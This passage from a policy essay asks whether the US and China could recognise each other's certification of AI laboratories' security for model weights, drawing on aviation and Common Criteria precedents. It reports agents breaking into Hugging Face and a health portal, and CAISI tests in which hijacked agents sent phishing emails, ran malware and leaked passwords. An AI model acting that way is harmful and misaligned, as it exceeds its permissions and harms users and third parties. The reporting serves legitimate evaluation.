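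The regulators also review a sample of each other's approvals on paper afterwards, can add visits if the results look bad, and share what they find. Either side can leave with sixty days' notice. These terms let the FAA start with modest trust and extend it if the Chinese work proves reliable. The Recognition Arrangement's limit, by contrast, is the same for every issuing member, however much the others trust it.

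Both countries wanted the agreement for commercial reasons. According to AVweb's *US, China Move To Accept Aircraft Certification*, American approval would make Chinese manufacturers more credible, and Boeing and other American companies would secure their access to the Chinese market. China also insisted on some reciprocity. It had begun to develop its own replacement parts industry and asked the United States to accept parts with Chinese approval, according to Aviation Maintenance Magazine.

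The subject matter also helped, because neither government wants an airliner to crash. A Chinese inspector who finds a cracked part therefore has little reason to hide it from the FAA, whereas an intelligence service may want a flaw in a firewall to stay there. Aviation regulators may still want to hide some problems to protect a national manufacturer or their own reputation. China has still not released its report on the crash of a China Eastern Boeing 737 in 2022.

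In November 2026 a US House committee cited that silence when it urged the FAA to stop certifying Chinese-made aircraft. According to The Straits Times' *US should not certify Chinese aircraft, restrict investments in China’s aerospace sector*, the committee also objected to Chinese subsidies and to technology that might reach the Chinese military. Only the complaint about the crash report bears directly on whether a Chinese safety finding is reliable. The FAA had not adopted the recommendation when *House Panel Calls for Ban on FAA Certification of Chinese Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reported it.

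Comac's C919 airliner, which would be the agreement's hardest test, has no American type certificate, and the company has not said it wants one. The Russian article *Над китайским самолетом COMAC C919 сгущаются тучи* (2026) reports that Comac is dealing only with the European regulator. It also reports that the United States suspended export licences for engines and equipment for Comac in 2025, and that GE Aerospace signed engine contracts worth $12.9 billion with Chinese airlines in November 2026. Trade on that scale gives both countries a reason to keep their regulators talking.

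### Writing the standard together

China has helped write the Common Criteria through the responsible ISO/IEC committee, which it joined in 2004. Russia's standards agency can also contribute as a member of ISO, though it is unclear how much it has worked on this standard.

This cooperation requires almost no trust in the other side's evaluations. A German expert can read a weak requirement for testing firewalls that a Chinese expert proposes and object to it, but when a Chinese laboratory reports that it tested a firewall thoroughly, the German has to trust the report or repeat the work. A skilled drafter might still get a harmful provision past the committee, but everyone can examine the published text, and a government that dislikes it can adopt a modified version.

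Joint drafting makes recognition easier to organise, since the parties at least agree on what a test should involve, but it has not led to recognition in China's case after more than twenty years.

### The conditions for recognition

One condition common to the cases with recognition is that the accepting state keeps a way to protect itself, whether or not it is friendly with the other state. Recognition therefore commits it to less than the term suggests. Pakistan can refuse Indian products because of their origin, members of the arrangement can ignore certificates for classified uses, and the FAA can examine a Chinese airliner almost from scratch.

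Where a state issues findings for others to accept, outsiders have also observed its officials at work. Indian and Malaysian certifiers audited Qatar, and the FAA and the CAAC spent years studying each other's systems. The arrangement's members are not known to have inspected CNITSEC or FSTEC in a comparable way. A consuming member does not need this inspection because it issues no findings for others to accept.

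Mutual recognition must also give both sides something they cannot easily get otherwise. Boeing needs Chinese approval to sell in China, and Comac would need American approval to sell in the United States. A Chinese router company can already get a Common Criteria certificate in Spain, so the Chinese government has little reason to negotiate recognition of CNITSEC's certificates.

The last condition is that the parties do not want to repeat each other's examinations. The FAA and the CAAC both wanted to avoid duplicating each other's work, and Bangladesh has no reason to duplicate a German evaluation. Recognition would save China and Russia work too, but they would lose something by not examining the products themselves.

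There are too few cases to tell whether all these conditions are necessary. India joined despite its own security concerns about foreign equipment, so wanting to examine products at home does not always keep a country out. A shared standard is not sufficient, since China and Russia have had one for over two decades without recognition. Nor does the evaluator have to be independent of intelligence services, since Canada and Spain belong to the arrangement without that independence.

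## Recognising AI laboratories' security between the United States and China

If a criminal group copied an American AI model that can break into computer networks, it could use the copy against Chinese hospitals as easily as against American ones. Each government therefore has some reason to care how well the other country's laboratories protect their models' weights. Both would care more if they agreed to keep certain models off the market, because a theft from a laboratory in either country would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

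Failures inside an AI company have already affected outsiders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A foreign government that read these reports would want to know how well OpenAI controls its models, even though neither report concerns stolen model weights.

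### What there is to recognise

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research institute RAND, proposed a five-level scale for protecting model weights. Each level describes the attackers that a laboratory at that level should probably be able to withstand.

| RAND level | Attackers the laboratory should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort |
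| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking services |
| 5 | The same services' top-priority operations |

A RAND level describes what a laboratory can resist, while an evaluation assurance level describes how deeply an evaluator examined something. Governments would need both kinds of information, because a laboratory's claim to be at "Level 3" is more credible if a competent team has spent six weeks trying to get in and failed. RAND defined the levels but does not certify laboratories against them.

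California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, but not to hire an outside auditor. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported, six American technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, and it is unclear whether the auditors will test defences against theft.

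China has a recommended national standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It deals mainly with training data and with what a service may generate, so compliance reveals little about who could copy a model's weights. CNITSEC could evaluate a laboratory's firewalls against GB/T 18336, but even excellent firewalls may not stop an employee with the right password from taking the weights.

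Recognition requires a certificate, and neither the United States nor China is known to issue one for the protection of model weights. The two governments would have to build certification schemes before they could discuss accepting each other's results.

### Open weights and what remains to steal

The developers of many of the best Chinese models publish the weights, which then need no protection from theft. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking are all open-weight. Moonshot released the more capable Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so they would have needed protection for at most eleven days after the launch.

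Chinese laboratories still have secret models, which they are training or have not released, and they may decide to keep a particularly dangerous one closed. But for now, a thief who wants the most capable model would rather break into an American laboratory. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

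Assurances about laboratory security would therefore be more useful to China than to the United States. China would learn something important from a reliable statement that American laboratories keep their weights safe. The United States would learn less from the matching Chinese statement, and might care more about what Chinese developers choose to publish. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own servers can get around its safeguards, and better security at Chinese laboratories would not prevent this.

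### The argument against recognition

The case that neither government will accept the other's certificates for AI laboratories can be set out in five premises.

1. A state accepts a foreign evaluation only if it trusts the evaluator or would lose little if the evaluation were wrong.
2. The United States and China do not trust each other's evaluators to report honestly on defences against state attackers.
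3. Each could lose a great deal by relying on a false report.
4. The state that receives the certificate is itself one of the likeliest attackers.
5. Evidence detailed enough to convince that state would also show it where to attack.

If the first three premises are true, neither state will accept a certificate alone. The obvious remedy would be to provide more evidence, but the last two premises give the laboratory a good reason to withhold it.

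A state can accept an evaluation if it keeps some way to check it, as the aviation agreement shows, so the claim that acceptance requires either trust or low stakes is too strong. Both governments already have a crude way to check an AI laboratory's security, which is to try to steal the model weights. An intelligence service that tries and fails has learned something about the laboratory's defences, although its government could hardly publish the result.

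Foreign vendors may fear that CNITSEC will keep the flaws it finds in their products secret, but a Chinese evaluator examining a Chinese AI laboratory has good reason to get flaws fixed, since China does not want to lose the weights either. The evaluator might, however, be tempted to tell Washington that a weak laboratory is strong, either to win a concession or to avoid embarrassment. An American evaluator reporting to Beijing would face the same temptation. False reporting is a narrower problem than a hidden back door, and it would be exposed if the weights later turned up on a criminal forum, which gives the evaluator some reason to be careful.

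How much a false certificate can harm a state depends on how the state uses it. If American officials read a Chinese report and change nothing, they lose nothing when it proves false. If they relax export controls on AI chips in return, or hold back an American model because China has promised to guard its own, a false report could do serious harm. So a government could welcome a foreign evaluation as information long before it based any decision on it.

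The receiving state is a likely attacker. American laboratories have the more capable models, which gives Chinese intelligence services a motive to attack, and American services presumably want to know what Chinese laboratories have not yet released.

A defender of recognition can answer that a treaty partner needs narrower assurance than a buyer does. A bank that buys a firewall wants protection from everyone, including the maker's government. Under an agreement with the United States, China would ask for proof that an American laboratory can keep out criminals, terrorists and perhaps other states, but not Chinese spies. Both governments want to keep dangerous models from such groups, whatever they intend to do to each other.

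This reply seems largely right. It suggests limiting a certificate to RAND's level 3, which covers criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and leaving defences against major intelligence services out of the exchange. The limits of the Recognition Arrangement reflect a similar choice.

Some of the third parties of concern are states with capable hackers, such as North Korea, and a level 3 certificate is little evidence that a laboratory can keep them out. If certificates named the highest level reached, Chinese intelligence would also learn that a laboratory certified at level 3 had not passed level 4. Using the wording "at least level 3" on every certificate, including those for laboratories that had reached a higher level, would avoid this second problem.

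That leaves the claim that convincing evidence helps an attacker, which depends on what the laboratory hands over.

### An exchange between two developers

Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each hold an unreleased model with a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, each model's weights take up about a terabyte. Each developer wants to show the other that an intruder who has taken over an employee's account could not copy its weights quickly.

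They might agree to limit the total rate at which data can leave the servers holding the weights, so that a full copy would take at least 100 days. For a terabyte of weights, that is 10¹² bytes over 8.64 million seconds, or about 116,000 bytes per second. This is roughly enough for a few hundred employees to receive text from the model at the same time, but a thief would have to go unnoticed for more than three months to copy all the weights.

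| What the American developer hands over | What the Chinese side learns | What it still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed standard | Nothing about the laboratory | That the laboratory applies the limit |
| The test method | How American testers would look for a way around the limit | That they ran the tests, and ran them well |
| A seat at the audit | That the limit held that day, along with details of the building, equipment and staff | That the servers on show hold the weights, and that the limit stays in place |
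| The full report | Every weakness the auditors found | That the auditors left nothing out |

Sharing the standard carries almost no risk, while sharing the method carries slightly more, because a list of test attacks shows which attacks each side knows about. Each side would probably leave out the techniques its own intelligence service uses, so the shared method would cover only attacks that both are willing to discuss. This may be good enough for a certificate of protection against criminals.

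In a witnessed audit, the American host could have the visiting auditors try to smuggle out a terabyte of random numbers instead of the real weights, so that a mistake during the test would reveal nothing valuable. But the auditors would still see which company made the network equipment and learn the names of the people who run it. Covering the labels and keeping the staff out of the room would help protect this information, but would also give the auditors less reason to believe that they are looking at the real system.

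The full report is the most convincing document, but it is also the most dangerous to share. If the auditors find a backup server that the limit does not cover, and the company needs three weeks to fix it, a Chinese reader who receives the report on the first day has three weeks to exploit the gap. Americans had the same worry about the ArcSight review, although here the weakness would be in the protection of the company's most valuable property. The company could withhold the report until it had fixed everything, but the reader would then have to trust the company's claim that the repairs worked.

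A signed statement saying only that the limit held would give an attacker almost no useful information, but the two sides would again have to decide whether they trust the person who signed it.

A full report therefore helps an attacker, a witnessed audit does so to some extent, and a standard or method hardly does. The American developer also gives up more than its partner if the Chinese developer publishes its weights soon afterwards, because the Chinese report then loses most of its value to thieves, while the American one stays useful for as long as the model and its defences remain in place.

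### American tests of Chinese models

The United States already evaluates Chinese AI models without asking China for a certificate. CAISI has published several such tests since September 2025. Where the reports discuss "security", the term refers to how easily an outsider can mislead the model. The tests do not examine the laboratories, including how well they guard the model weights.

In the first evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. It ran the models as agents carrying out tasks for a user and planted malicious instructions to divert them. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow these instructions. In the simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When the testers used a common trick for getting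 around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A Chinese reader could fairly question the neutrality of an evaluator whose minister talks like that. CAISI's later reports give some grounds for confidence because they also contain results that favour the Chinese models. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded.

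The V4 Pro report is the most useful for the question of recognition because it compares a developer's claims with an outsider's measurements. DeepSeek reported that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI judged it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference came mostly from the choice of tests. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, they scored 44 and 78.

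CAISI combined the results with a statistical model from school testing. It treats each AI model as a pupil with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

The fitted abilities, rescaled like chess ratings, were 800 for V4 Pro and 1260 for GPT-5.5. On this scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. The calculation weights five fields equally, including mathematics, where the two models scored nearly the same. A different weighting would change the gap.

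CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to rule out errors in its setup. DeepSeek apparently reported real figures but selected benchmarks on which its model did well. Outsiders cannot check the PortBench result in the same way because CAISI has not published the test. If it did, developers could train on the test and the scores would mean less. CAISI therefore has the same problem as the AI laboratory with its audit report, since the evidence that would persuade a sceptic loses its value when it is shared.

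Other reports follow a similar design. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but it scored 40 per cent on one set of hacking challenges, against 73.5 per cent for GPT-5. CAISI also found that the model agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. By July 2026 the gap in hacking ability had narrowed. CAISI put GLM-5.2, released in June, at about the level of an American model from February. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks that asked it to turn known browser flaws into working attacks.

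The test of Kimi K3 came closest to the danger that makes stolen weights a concern for foreign governments. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI in which the model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into the network completely. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and there were no consequences for actions that would normally set off an alarm, so the result applies to small, badly protected companies. In 41 attempts at exploiting browser flaws, Kimi K3 never took complete control of a program, whereas the best American models did so in 20 on average.

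Chinese developers have mostly reported their own results. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. It is unclear whether the Chinese government has formally responded to any of these reports.

Open weights make most of this possible. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not have shown the examiners a specially prepared version. A Chinese institute has no such access to GPT-5.5 and could at most test the public version with its safeguards on, whereas CAISI tested the American models' abilities with some safeguards disabled. China is therefore the easier country to check in this field, although it is usually the one criticised for secrecy. However, downloading a released model does not help anyone judge how DeepSeek protects its next one.

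### Inspectors, third countries and devices

If certificates are not enough, a government could send its own inspectors. The United States and Russia did this under New START, their last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, although none took place after March 2020. An American officer could count the warheads on a Russian missile without learning how to disable it, but an inspector who studies how an AI laboratory prevents its models from being copied would learn something that helps to copy them.

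The host also needs a reason to accept inspection. Huawei let British reviewers study its code for ten years because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. An American AI developer with no comparable business in China has little to gain from admitting Chinese inspectors, so its government would have to compel or pay it.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses joint projects by how far they could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable. By these criteria, the traffic limit in the example above is a promising subject for joint work, but a visit to the servers is not, because it exposes sensitive information and brings a potential thief into the building.

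A third country could send the assessors instead. Singapore and Malaysia both issue Common Criteria certificates, so they have experience supervising evaluations for foreign governments. They also have ties to both sides. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* describes two rival groupings, the American-led Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Malaysia belongs to the Chinese grouping. Singapore signed a Pax Silica declaration in November and within days was discussing practical AI cooperation with Beijing.

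A Singaporean team could examine both laboratories and tell each government only whether the other's laboratory had passed. This would be much less dangerous than sharing the full report, because the list of weaknesses would stay in Singapore, but it would also make Singapore a target for theft. The assessors would need to protect both laboratories' secrets from two of the world's most capable intelligence services, and to judge defences that specialists in much larger countries find difficult to assess. Their task looks manageable if the certificate covers only attackers no more capable than criminal gangs. If the American rule on test laboratories is a guide, even a small Chinese state shareholding could also disqualify a company from doing the assessment.

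Devices could replace some of the people. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check whether a country follows rules on large-scale AI development. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They focus mainly on what a country does with its computers rather than how well it guards the weights, and they expect much of the technology still needs development. But a monitoring device would suit the traffic limit rather well.

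For nuclear inspections, British and Norwegian researchers built an instrument that measures radiation from a sealed container and shows only a pass or a fail, so an inspector can confirm a property of a warhead without learning its design. A similar device on an AI laboratory's outgoing cable could show a green light as long as traffic stayed below 116,000 bytes per second.

Both sides would have to trust the box. China would suspect an American-built box of reporting compliance whatever the traffic, and the American developer would suspect a Chinese-built one of copying the traffic. They could design it together, build ten identical boxes, install one chosen at random and let each side take several of the others apart. This would in effect be a joint product evaluation, which China and the Recognition Arrangement's members have never managed for firewalls. However, a box that only counts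 bytes is much simpler than a firewall, and nobody would need to keep its design secret. It would be harder to find out whether the laboratory has a second cable that bypasses the box, which would take an inspector or an employee willing to talk.

Security features inside AI chips raise the same question of trust on a larger scale. The most advanced chips come from American companies, and China is replacing them with its own, so the two countries may soon have few chips in common that could include such features.

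### Incident notices and the dialogue of 2026

A government could also ask to be told when something goes wrong, instead of relying on assurances. The United States and China have made the most progress on this idea. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), they held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. At the end of the visit, they agreed to hold the next exchange in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents.

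ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which match almost word for word, except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text uses AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. Both texts cover an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel". Neither passage mentions laboratory security, audits or the acceptance of each other's tests. The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the American announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would share.

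On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods in this way would not commit either government to believe the other's results, and it is about as far as the two developers in the example could go without much risk.

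Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to address AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. It is also unclear whether officials held the exchange planned for November.

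Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions, which is the most specific result of the meeting. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise was easy to make because neither side had to show the other anything.

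The talks have not eased the competition over chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

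The incident channel could still be useful, because a government can act on a warning without trusting the sender very much. If American officials report that a criminal group has copied a model that is good at breaking into networks, Chinese banks can look for signs of an attack that same day, and would lose only some staff time if the warning were false.

Before that can work, each government has to hear about incidents from its own companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules on reporting, then an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and technical staff to run the channel. The threshold in the California act would probably make a warning to China come too late, because developers must report the theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

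The two governments would also have to be willing to report a theft. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven attack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. A theft of weights causes no such harm at first, and reporting one means admitting that a leading laboratory failed to protect its model. American investigators might accept that embarrassment if they suspected a criminal gang, but they would have little reason to use the channel if they suspected Chinese intelligence, because reporting the theft would alert the thieves that it had been detected.
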